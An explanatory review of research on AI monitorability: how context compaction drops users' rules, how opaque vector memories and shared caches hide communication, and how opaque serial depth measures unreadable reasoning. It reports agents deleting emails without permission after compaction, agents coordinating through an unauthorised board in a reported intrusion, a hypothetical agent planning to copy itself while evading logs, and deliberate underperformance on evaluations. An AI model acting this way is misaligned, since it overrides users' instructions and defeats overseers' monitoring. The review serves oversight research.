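When an agent's context is about 90–95% full, the software that runs the agent usually asks the model to summarise its work so far, then deletes the old context and starts a new one from the summary (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). Developers call this context compaction. It removes 90–99% of the tokens, and two runs may keep different things, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). Each summary is also used to write the next one (*Prune the Summary, Not the History*, 2026), so a detail that the first one omits is usually gone for good.

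*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument that some loss is unavoidable. If $C(H)$ is the summary of a history $H$, there must be different histories with the same summary:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

If a user said "delete nothing before Friday" in one history and "delete nothing before Monday" in the other, and both summaries say "wait before deleting", no later step can recover the day from the summary. A vector memory of limited size would have the same problem.

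Summaries tend to lose exact values and exceptions first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary that says a cancer drug works against several related enzymes but leaves out the measurements that distinguish them. Summaries can also lose instructions about how to work. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

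Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept 17% of such rules on average. Most of the summarising models were fairly small, but Salle and colleagues found a similar problem with frontier models. In one of their benchmarks, an agent has to recreate a program without copying the original, going online or wrapping the original in new code. The first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

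Compaction did much less damage to task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one benchmark, replicating machine-learning papers, where it scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the entire old context to a file that the agent could consult, but this didn't improve scores. Their explanation is that an agent on these benchmarks can reread its own files to find out what it has done. A user's instruction, by contrast, often exists only in the context.

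Little of this is the fault of text itself, since a rule like "don't delete anything yet" fits easily into a sentence. 

When Wang and colleagues had a separate program copy the user's rules from the conversation and append them to the summary, over 90% of the rules survived. Rules are lost mostly because the summariser leaves them out.

Summaries can lose reasoning as well as rules. GPT-5.4's score on replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when Salle and colleagues removed its written reasoning from the context before it wrote each summary. The same change did not affect two other models.

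### Memories that stay in vectors

An agent could instead save its keys and values. The software stores this cache on disk while the model reads a project's documentation, then loads it before a new conversation a week later. Attention then works as if the model had just read the documentation. If the documentation still exists, this saves time and hides nothing, because the same model could compute the cache again from the text. The memory becomes opaque when the agent stores vectors that can't be recomputed from any surviving text, such as hidden states it selected during earlier work, and feeds them back in as inputs.

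Test-time training puts the memory into the weights. The model reads a passage $x^{(k)}$, measures how badly it predicted the tokens, and adjusts its weights $\theta$ slightly before it reads on:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(x^{(k)};\, \theta_k\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The passage can then leave the context, since the new weights retain some trace of it. To find out what the model remembers, a person would have to interpret a small change spread over billions of numbers.

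Redwood Research distinguishes two ways of updating a model's weights as it reads. The simpler one, dynamic evaluation, only trains the model to better predict the text it is reading, and nothing teaches it to use the updates as notes. A 2025 method called TTT-E2E adds an outer round of training that chooses the starting weights to make later updates as useful as possible. Redwood is more worried about this method because the training signal passes through the updates and could teach the model to record its thinking in them.

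### Passing a cache to another model

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method for passing information between models without text. Two models, the sharer and the receiver, read the same question and build their own caches. A small trained network, the fuser, combines the two caches at each layer and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A gate controls which layers receive the addition. The receiver then answers in text, and neither model's weights change.

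The main test paired a 0.6-billion-parameter receiver with a 0.5-billion-parameter sharer on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The comparison below averages the four scores.

| What the receiver had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 37.0% |
| Extra training, no sharer | 41.5% |
| A written analysis from the sharer | 42.6% |
| A fuser, with a copy of itself as sharer | 46.4% |
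| A fuser, with the other model as sharer | 48.0% |

On one benchmark, the sharer took 1.3 seconds to write its analysis, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to communication between the models, because a fuser with no second model achieved three quarters of the full system's improvement over extra training alone. The written analysis was also at a disadvantage because nobody had trained the receiver to use it.

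*Draft-KV* (2026) reports that giving the receiver the sharer's cache for a different question left accuracy almost unchanged. As sharer size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the sharer's own accuracy rose by about 30 points, but the pair's accuracy rose by only 3.5.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system whose agents produce no text except the final answer. The agents are copies of one model with different instructions, for example a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, which writes the answer. The planner reads the question and then reasons in vectors, as Coconut does, for up to 80 steps, using a fixed matrix like LaTER's to adapt each hidden state. The software then places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's, layer by layer, and the critic continues in the same way.

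This needs no training, and it ran about four times as fast as the same team communicating in text. Accuracy improved by an average of 2.8% over text. With an 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, or one more problem out of 30, while token use fell from 38,596 to 8,953. Zou and colleagues also calculate that vector steps could be 377 times as efficient as text for a model of this size. That figure again compares capacity, and the small gain in accuracy suggests that the agents needed little of the extra capacity.

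### One note, handed over twice

Suppose one agent has four facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and a second agent must identify who keeps "zevrlel". Written as text, the four facts take about 135 characters. The second agent splits the text into tokens and runs them through its layers to compute its own keys and values. When it reaches the question, it uses attention to find the matching line.

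To send a note as vectors, the first agent passes on the keys and values it has already computed. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, stores 73,728 numbers per token, so a note of about 40 tokens becomes about 3 million numbers, or 6 megabytes. The second agent can then start on the question without reading the note. If both agents are the same model, the second agent gains no facts that the text lacked, because the text determines the keys and values. It could gain something more only from work the first agent did without writing it down.

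In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) used notes like this to test three released systems. They drew the names and words at random, so the receiver could not already know them, and offered four possible answers. As a control, they delivered a cache made from a different note. KVComm, the third system, sends the cache from only some layers, 11 of 36 in this test.

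| System | Cache of the right note | Cache of a different note | Note as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 99.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS delivered the facts perfectly. With the wrong note it did worse than guessing because the receiver used the note, and about 64% of its answers matched it. Cache-to-Cache delivered nothing that the test could detect. However, its designers built it for models that both see the question, and Cheng and colleagues tested only one released version. The text column shows that the task could be solved from words, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two media because the text went directly into the receiver's prompt.

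The results changed on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone. With LatentMAS on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on school mathematics was 93.68% whether the cache came from the right problem or a different one. On medical questions, a cache filled with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. Having a well-formed cache therefore mattered a good deal on the medical questions, but its content hardly mattered. Cheng and colleagues confirm that a cache can carry information, but their results undermine the idea that LatentMAS's benchmark gains come from shared thoughts. The results don't affect its savings in time and tokens.

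*Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of 18 such systems, likewise finds no general advantage over text. According to the review, the case for vectors is strongest where the agents are compatible and writing or reading text takes a lot of computation.

### What else text is good for

Two models must be closely compatible to share a cache. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave one model a passage and a second model the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second model could answer 18% of the questions without help. When they replaced its keys with very similar ones that it had produced itself on other texts, it answered none. Attention divides a fixed total weight among keys, so a small error can shift weight to the wrong token. The second model did much better when it kept its own cache and could also attend to the first model's, but only if the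 two models were closely related. When the first model came from a different family, every method of sharing did no better than sending no message.

A trained fuser can connect models from different model families, but each pairing needs its own fuser. Ten different models that all exchange caches would need 90, counting each direction separately. Text needs no fusers, and it works for tasks that nobody planned for. The vector channels in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) had to be trained for a particular task, and first attempts to reuse them on different tasks brought no detectable benefit.

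Text is also easy to correct and search. If "zevrlel" in the note is a mistake, anyone can change the word. In a cache, the keys and values of every later token may already contain traces of the mistake, so the safe fix is to correct the text and recompute everything after it. A text search for "zevrlel" finds every note that mentions it, while a vector search returns the entries with the most similar vectors, whether or not they mention it.

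Keeping memories in text matters most when a developer replaces the model. The new model can immediately read the old one's text files, but it may not be able to read the old caches, and changes made to the old weights don't carry over. A company that kept years of an agent's experience only in vectors would have to translate them, keep the old model running, or lose them. That gives developers a practical reason to keep text copies, whatever they think about oversight.

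### Slow loops and shared caches

Redwood considers opaque memories "somewhat less concerning" than reasoning loops like Coconut's, because the memories work on a longer timescale. It also discusses a definition that would permit opaque loops that advance only once a day or a week. This seems right as far as hidden reasoning is concerned. An agent that updates a vector memory daily makes 365 updates a year, while a fast loop could run thousands of steps in one answer. If the agent reasons in text between updates, a monitor can also read that reasoning.

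Slowness offers little protection for storage, however, because an agent needs only one write and one read to pass a finished plan to a later session. Redwood acknowledges part of this problem, calling it scary to train a model to store and fetch information in ways people can't understand.

Redwood Research warns that shared caches could allow worrying hidden communication while adding little opaque serial depth, its measure of how long a computation can run without a readable step. A cached result from one layer can feed only higher layers, in both the sending and receiving models, so a thousand agents could pool their caches and the longest chain of dependent steps could still be about as long as one forward pass. Redwood therefore suggests also tracking the total computation in any group of models that exchange something other than readable tokens. It would like developers to avoid such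 groups even if they build deeply recurrent models.

The signal-word experiment supports the warning, since a single transfer moved every fact and left no message to read. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy because there is no readable message. *Hidden Messages* rejects this, because vectors may contain sensitive information even if people can't read them.

### Private meanings for ordinary words

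Outsiders may not understand messages even when they are kept in text. In the guessing game that Baronchelli describes, agents came to use colour words for objects that had no colour. His group also tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated towns and from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Most names stayed local, but some spread. In one town, "clean null" came to mean that a sound test of a claim had found nothing, and one agent made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. Someone reading the code would recognise both words, but would need to know what the tool counted as a sound test.

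The same thing happened outside the laboratory. Baronchelli cites the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, when about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board. They used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions that affected shared infrastructure, and one agent built a system called RESETWATCH to record when their environment was reset.

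Compaction could make such terms harder to follow, since a summary may keep a short name and drop the conversation that gave it meaning. A reader who has the messages can still look up earlier uses of a term and compare them with what the agents did next, which is how Baronchelli proposes to learn the term's meaning.

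## How much a model can compute between readable steps

Written reasoning is a good target for a monitor only if the model can't do the same reasoning without writing. Schulz's safety argument assumes that dangerous reasoning is too long to do without writing, so it matters how long a computation can run between one piece of text and the next. Counting layers gives a rough answer, but nobody has settled what counts as a layer, especially in new designs. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through a readable step.

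### Counting the steps that have to wait

The measure comes from the theory of circuits. A circuit here is a diagram of gates, each of which performs a simple operation on one or two numbers, such as adding them or picking the larger. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to how long a computation would take with unlimited processors. A circuit can add eight numbers by adding four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, for seven additions at a depth of 3. Adding 4,096 numbers the same way takes 4,095 additions but a depth of only 12.

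For a network that computes the function $f$,

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{length}(P).$$

The formula takes the minimum over circuits because any computation can have wasteful circuits. It also limits circuit size, since otherwise a huge lookup table of every possible input and its answer could replace any network. Nobody can find the true minimum for a large model, so every published figure is an upper bound that researchers get by writing out one circuit and measuring it.

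To get from depth to opaque serial depth, one marks some points in the computation as readable and measures only the stretches between them. If $u$ is a readable point and $f^u$ is the function that computes it from earlier readable points, then

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\ \text{Depth}(f^u).$$

An ordinary transformer can be read at every token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens has made 10,000 forward passes one after another, but its opaque serial depth is still that of a single pass at the full context length. If it reasons in vectors, as Coconut does, each vector step adds another pass to its opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would like AI systems to have high serial depth and low opaque serial depth, so that they can think for a long time but have to write as they go.

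The measure ignores how much arithmetic a model does in parallel. A forward pass over a long context already involves an enormous amount, and a larger model does more. But a long plan needs steps done in sequence, because each depends on the result of earlier ones. Suppose an agent wants to run an unauthorised copy of itself on its developer's machines. It has to think of a way in, notice that a log would record it, find a way round the log, and check whether that spoils an earlier part of the plan. A larger model could consider more ways in at once, but it would still have to find a flaw before it could fix it.

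Complexity theory offers some support for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning in Markov decision processes, where each action changes the situation that the next action has to deal with. Computers can solve such problems in a reasonable time, but if some widely believed conjectures hold, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size cannot. Results like this describe how difficulty grows with problem size, and they don't show that any particular plot is too long for one forward pass. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* also grants that models can do some harmful things without much serial reasoning.

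### What makes a step readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind leave that choice to whoever uses the measure, but they suggest two ways to make it. One is to test whether someone who sees only that point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at what training rewarded. If a model learned to produce an output by imitating human text, the words in it probably mean roughly what they mean to people, unless later training has changed their meaning too much.

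Redwood Research turned the idea about training into fixed rules, first in a blog post of September 2026 and then in the paper of November. By these rules, an output is readable if it meets four conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce it by predicting material that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text, and so do the outputs of other models that meet the conditions.
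2. Nobody has added new symbols. Nearly all the tokens must have their meaning from that early training, apart from markers with a fixed purpose, such as one that ends a response.
3. Nobody has retrained the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of hidden states.
4. Training sends no gradients back through the tokens. Gradients tell the software how a small change in each number would affect the loss.

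The least obvious condition is that gradients must not flow from later passes back through the tokens. An ordinary model samples each token at random, and gradients stop there because a sampled token can't be changed by a tiny amount. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only texts the model itself produced, so its search starts among texts that resemble human writing. If gradients could flow through, they would directly adjust the numbers passed forward so that they worked better in the next pass, whether or not the result still corresponded to a word. Redwood thinks the other conditions already rule this out, but lists this one separately because gradient flow seems an especially likely way for tokens to lose their meaning.

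### From layers to a number

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens, Redwood gives the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs. In each layer, the longest path includes four large sums whose length depends on the width $d$, and one sum over the context. The 17 consists of 7 for a sum inside an attention head of 128 numbers, 2 because one of the four large sums is usually four times as long as the hidden state, and 8 for everything else.

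Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since $8{,}192 = 2^{13}$ and $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$,

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160.$$

If the model runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth doubles to 10,320. If it passes hidden states from one forward pass to the next for 1,000 steps, the depth is 5.16 million. Making the context eight times as long adds only 180 to the depth. These figures are counts of individual gates, so they aren't comparable with the operation counts in *13 Arguments*.

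Brown-Cohen and colleagues published depths for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They calculated the depths both by hand, which can take several hours for a new design, and with a program, which takes a few seconds.

| Model | Depth by hand | Depth from the program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

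The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. The program also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of the many small networks in each layer to process any one token. That model uses 11 billion parameters per token, about as many as Gemma 3 12B, but has only 28 layers.

Redwood's count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that the DeepMind rules give for the same model. (The approximation above gives 1,976.) Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate often does work that takes several under the DeepMind rules. Depth figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the counting rules.

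No open model that reasons in text is deeper than 17,000 by Redwood's rules, and Redwood would be surprised if any secret model were more than twice that deep. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If developers keep increasing training computation fivefold a year, depth should grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Looping through all the layers twice doubles depth immediately. A thousand latent steps amount to about ten doublings, which would take about 35 years at that rate.

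### Hard cases

The rules give clear answers for ordinary chains of thought and for Coconut. Other designs show more of what the rules measure.

| Design | What one step passes to the next | Depth compared with one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that has drifted into garbled text | Ordinary tokens | The same |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Invented tokens | Multiplied by the number of steps |
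| Mamba | Tokens, and a vector memory with a simple update rule | Moderately higher |
| Text diffusion with tokens only | A page of tokens | The same |
| Text diffusion with hidden vectors | A page of tokens and vectors | Many times higher |

Garbled reasoning counts as readable even if no person or monitor can understand it, because the figure is meant to be available before training, when nobody can predict how far a model's language will drift. Redwood also suspects that researchers will find it easier to keep reasoning legible if models remain shallow and so still depend on their text.

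Redwood's rule does not count invented tokens as readable. If the 60-layer model wrote 128 of the abstract tokens that Ramji and colleagues describe, its opaque serial depth would be about 660,000, even though such a chain carries very little information. Redwood considered an alternative rule that would count any sufficiently narrow channel as readable, whatever its symbols mean. That rule would be easier to state formally, but it would treat invented tokens like English, and Redwood prefers its own rule because invented tokens could be hard to monitor. A limit on bits also has a loophole, since one pass could easily store thousands of bits in a cache for later passes to use.

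Mamba is a design that reads text without ordinary attention. Each layer keeps a vector memory $m$ and updates it at every token, so it seems to contain an unreadable chain as long as the text. But the update has the form $m_t = A_t m_{t-1} + b_t$, where $A_t$ and $b_t$ don't depend on the memory, and two such updates combine into one of the same form:

$$A_2(A_1 m + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,m + (A_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

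A circuit can therefore combine the updates in pairs, as it does when adding numbers, and process 131,072 of them in 17 rounds. Depth depends on the function, not on how the software runs it, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. In a recurrent network without such a shortcut, depth grows in proportion to text length. Kimi-K3, a recent open model, uses a related design with a somewhat larger overhead. Redwood finds its extra depth mildly concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

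Text diffusion models revise a whole page at once. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens from one round to the next, so each round starts from readable text and the depth is limited to one pass. DiffusionGemma also passes on a vector for each position. Redwood counts those vectors as unreadable, and the model's high depth comes almost entirely from that choice. However, Engels and colleagues could decode most of the vectors they tested. Redwood expects even token-only diffusion to be harder to follow than ordinary writing, because so much changes at once. Requiring models to write only a little text per pass could address this, but Redwood left that requirement out because it did not expect it to make much difference.

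In looped transformers, a small change to the cache can greatly increase the depth of unreadable computation. If each repetition keeps its own keys and values, looping $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$. Geiping and colleagues also tried sharing the cache between repetitions to save memory. The early repetitions at a new token can then read results from late repetitions at previous tokens, so an unreadable chain of computation can pass through the whole loop at one token and continue through it again at the next. *An Operationalization* points out that depth then grows with the number of tokens, as it does in Coconut, even though the model still writes ordinary text.

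The rule against retraining tokens as another kind of data is meant to catch vector reasoning disguised as text. A developer could use a natural language autoencoder to turn each final hidden state into a block of text, turn the text back into a vector, and feed it into the next pass. If the blocks were long enough to rebuild the vector almost perfectly, Redwood would count the model as deep, because it would be reasoning in vectors even though every step seemed to go through English. Further training could also turn the text into an arbitrary code.

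### What the figure leaves out

A shallow model can still be hard to monitor. Its developer might train it to do several steps of reasoning in one pass, which shortens the text without changing the depth. The model might also learn from the outputs of a much deeper one and pick up skills it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text. For this reason, Redwood asks companies to disclose when they train models on the outputs of deep ones.

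Depth also doesn't measure how well a model uses its layers, which can improve without adding more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, reason better without writing out their steps. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence of this relationship. Two models of the same depth could therefore differ a lot in how much they can work out without writing anything down.

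Redwood accepts these gaps because a company can work out the depth from the design, the training recipe and the intended use before it spends anything on training, when the plan is still easy to change. The alternatives mostly require a finished model and have their own problems.

A rule requiring reasoning to look like English would give companies a reason to train it to look that way, and it might then reveal less about what the model was doing. Another option is to reword each step of the reasoning and test whether the model does as well. If it does, that is good evidence that the model relies on what the words mean, but nobody can know the result in advance. A third option is to measure what a model can do without writing. This is closer to what people worry about, but the result depends on how much researchers train the model for the test. With too little practice, a model may not use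 its full ability, or may underperform on purpose, while heavy fine-tuning may teach it abilities it didn't have.

### Proposals for companies

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, applied this to architecture in an issue brief with the same title. The Forum advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work, "all else equal", until interpretability methods provide similar insight, though it says other considerations may override this advice.

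The advice applies only when all else is equal, but a company would adopt latent reasoning because it made models better or cheaper. The advice therefore has little force in the cases where it would matter most. Still, the Forum says the harm to monitoring should count as a significant disadvantage, and it gives the example of a developer turning down a slight capability gain that would make the reasoning much less legible.

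In September, Redwood Research proposed that each company regularly publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across its general-purpose models, and that outside evaluators verify it. The reports would cover every model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. Companies can more easily stop work on a design at the prototype stage, and scientists can't study how architecture affects monitoring if they only hear about finished products.

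Companies would also publish a policy on architecture, covering which designs they think could allow much more hidden reasoning, what test results would persuade them that such a design could still be monitored safely, and how they would weigh performance against monitoring. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computation and staff goes into such designs.

### Objections

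Architecture is among the things AI companies most want to keep secret. Redwood admits that its proposal would make them share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it. It also tries to limit how much they would share. Evaluators would not need to see the design, because it might be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. A company could also state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, counting both by the same rules. Outsiders could then work out the actual depth. They can't do that from the comparison OpenAI's chief scientist has made between the company's current models and GPT-4, because GPT-4's design is secret.

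Even if a company reported its model's depth only as a multiple of an ordinary open model's, a multiple of 500 would show everyone, including competitors, that the company had built a model that reasons in vectors. No version of the proposal could hide this, because it is the fact Redwood thinks the public should know.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values the work of independent evaluators but thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of verifying and auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This objection is weaker against depth than against most safety claims, since depth has a definition and a procedure for calculating it. But although an auditor could confirm that a model has a depth of 10,320, there is no agreed method for judging whether that is too much.

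Companies may also object that they would lose performance. Redwood's reporting scheme doesn't forbid deep models, so it has little direct effect on performance. The Forum's advice could reduce performance more. The published gains from latent reasoning have been modest so far, but nobody outside the companies knows how large they would be in a much bigger model. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

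The most technical objection is that depth is a poor proxy even for hidden serial reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, each of the 61 layers runs two series of simple rescalings of 16 numbers, and each series adds about 100 to the depth. These operations add about 12,200 in total, although they use no learned parameters and could not hold a plan. Leaving them out makes the longest path 25% shorter. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition and suggests that companies explain such cases. To do so, they would need to disclose only how much computation and how many learned parameters the operations involve. Redwood also hopes that someone will devise a version of the measure that gives less weight to trivial operations.

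Redwood replies that errors of this size hardly matter compared with the changes it worries about most, which would multiply depth by hundreds or thousands. This is convincing for a model that reasons in vectors for 1,000 steps, but less so for one that loops its layers two or three times. In that case, an error of 25% is a substantial part of the difference, and better training at the same depth could matter as much as the loop.

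## Readable checkpoints: designs and guarantees

Opaque serial depth depends on how far apart a model's readable points are. An ordinary model has one after every forward pass, but a developer could space them out, so that the model computes in its own vectors for a short stretch and then has to put its progress into words before continuing. This design might keep some of the speed of latent reasoning, and people would still have text to read at regular intervals.

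This idea has no agreed name or standard statement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call readable text in the middle of a computation an "interpretable bottleneck", but they use the idea to measure models and don't propose a design. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, comes closest with "explicit-latent interleaving", its category for models that alternate between words and vectors. It gives efficiency as the motive, since many intermediate steps don't need to be written out in full. People who build such models mostly want them to write less, so their designs usually keep the vectors after the model has written its words.

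### Two kinds of checkpoint

How often the model writes matters less than whether its hidden state goes forward afterward. A text-only checkpoint passes forward only the text, while a report checkpoint passes forward both the hidden state and text describing it.

Suppose a model alternates between $m$ latent steps and a checkpoint of at most $n$ tokens. With text-only checkpoints, the procedure is:

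1. Read the task and all earlier checkpoints as text.
2. Take $m$ latent steps, feeding each top hidden state back in as the next input.
3. Write a checkpoint of at most $n$ tokens.
4. Delete every vector computed since step 2 began, including those computed while writing.
5. Add the checkpoint to the text and return to step 1.

With report checkpoints, it is:

1. Read the task.
2. Take $m$ latent steps.
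3. Have a decoder turn the latest hidden state into a description of at most $n$ tokens.
4. Keep the hidden state and the cache, and return to step 2.

Write $x$ for the task, $z_k$ for the hidden state at the end of stretch $k$, and $c_k$ for the text written there. In both procedures the text comes from the hidden state, but the hidden state comes from different things:

$$\text{text-only: } z_k = F(x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}), \qquad \text{report: } z_k = F(x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}).$$

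After a text-only checkpoint, the model continues from the text alone, like a day nurse who knows nothing about the night except what is in the night nurse's notes. With a report checkpoint, the model produces text but also keeps its hidden state, so removing the text would not change the later computation unless the text is fed back. Some report designs do feed it back, which adds the $c$ terms to the second equation, but the hidden state can still carry information forward without passing it through the text.

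### The leak through the cache

To be text-only, a checkpoint must delete the latent steps' keys and values from the cache as well as the top hidden state. An ordinary transformer's cache is harmless because software can recompute it from the text, and its lower layers contain the results of only a few layers of computation. But the tenth latent step takes the top hidden state of the ninth as its input, so even its first layer contains the result of nine full passes. If its keys and values stay in the cache, the next stretch of latent steps can attend to them in one of its lowest layers and build on them for another ten passes. After 100 stretches, the longest unread chain would be about 1,000 passes, the same as if the model had written no text at the checkpoints.

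The leak can also carry far more information than the checkpoint. Qwen3-8B stores 73,728 numbers per position in its cache, so ten latent steps leave 737,280 numbers, or about 11.8 million bits at 16 bits each. A 50-token checkpoint can carry at most 830 bits.

The checkpoint's own tokens also leak information. The model attends to its latent steps while it writes, so the keys and values of the written tokens contain more than the words do. Software therefore has to delete those keys and values as well, then run the finished text through the model again. This takes little time, because the model can read all 50 tokens in parallel. Any other store of vectors needs the same treatment. Redwood Research counts a chain of opaque memories towards depth just as it counts a chain of latent steps.

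Deletion also affects how training can change the text. If sampled text is the only link between two stretches, the training signal from the later stretch can't flow back into the hidden state behind the text, but in a report design it can. Redwood warns that this backward flow may change what the words mean even if no gradient passes through the tokens, because later losses reshape the hidden states that produce them. It is less worried when the model keeps learning to predict human text at the same time.

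### How much stays unread

The 60-layer model worked through earlier has a depth of 5,160 per pass by Redwood's formula. With a text-only checkpoint every ten latent steps, its unread depth is

$$10 \times 5{,}160 = 51{,}600,$$

plus at most one more pass to begin the text. It stays there however long the task is.

The text limits how much passes from one stretch to the next. At 16.6 bits per token, 50 tokens carry at most 830 bits. A plan that takes more than one stretch to work out must fit into those 830 bits, or the model must redo part of the work.

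A depth of 51,600 is still three times 17,000, a level that no open text-reasoning model exceeds. At the 22% annual growth that Redwood projects for ordinary models, a tenfold increase would take nearly 12 years. Checkpoints at this interval would stop hidden reasoning from growing with the length of the task, but it would start from a much higher level.

Report checkpoints limit neither the depth of the computation nor the information the model carries forward. The hidden state passes intact from each stretch to the next, so 1,000 latent steps have a depth of 5.16 million however many reports the decoder writes. The 830-bit limit applies only to what a reader learns.

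### Systems that continue from text alone

An ordinary chain of thought is the extreme case of text-only checkpoints, because the model writes a token after every pass. A looped transformer that writes a token after a few loops has a slightly longer interval between checkpoints. The difference can be small, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. But if the loops share one cache, as in a variant that Geiping and colleagues tried, results from late loops at one token reach early loops at the next, and the token no longer works as a checkpoint.

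DiffusionGemma has a much longer interval, because it passes vectors through up to 48 rounds of revision before carrying only text to the next page. If nobody can read those vectors, Engels and colleagues put its unread depth at up to 608,016, compared with 21,235 for the comparable Gemma 4 model. So a general-purpose model with 26 billion parameters already works in long, partly hidden stretches with text in between, although its developers chose the design for other reasons.

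Software that summarises an agent's full context routinely carries out the deletion step, because the model restarts from the summary alone. This doesn't reduce unread depth if the model was already writing out its reasoning, and Redwood puts that depth at a single pass with or without summaries. Text-only checkpoints can also lose content that is easy to put into words, as the summaries that kept only 17% of users' working rules did.

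### Decoders trained alongside latent steps

Nearly all designs that reason mainly in vectors use report checkpoints, if they have checkpoints at all. The decoder in Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), *SIM-CoT*, began as a fix for unstable training. They trained Coconut on school mathematics with increasing numbers of latent steps. Accuracy generally rose up to four steps, then fell to 12.5% at five. In the failed model, the vectors had become nearly identical, and the logit lens showed mostly numbers and almost no plus or times signs.

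Coconut's training loss covers only text that comes after the vectors, so nothing tells the model which vector should hold which step. Wei and colleagues added a second network, a decoder, which receives one latent vector $z_k$ and has to write out the $k$-th step $s_k$ of a worked solution, such as "12 × 3 = 36". For a question $x$ with answer $a$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1 \sum_k \log p_{\text{dec}}(s_k \mid z_k) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log p(a \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_K),$$

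where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each part counts. The training signal flows through the decoder into the latent steps, so the model learns to produce vectors from which someone could write the solution. After training, the decoder can be thrown away or kept for reading.

| GPT-2 on school mathematics | Accuracy | Average tokens and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.7% | 27.6 |
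| Coconut | 36.6% | 12.2 |
| Coconut trained with the decoder | 44.8% | 12.2 |

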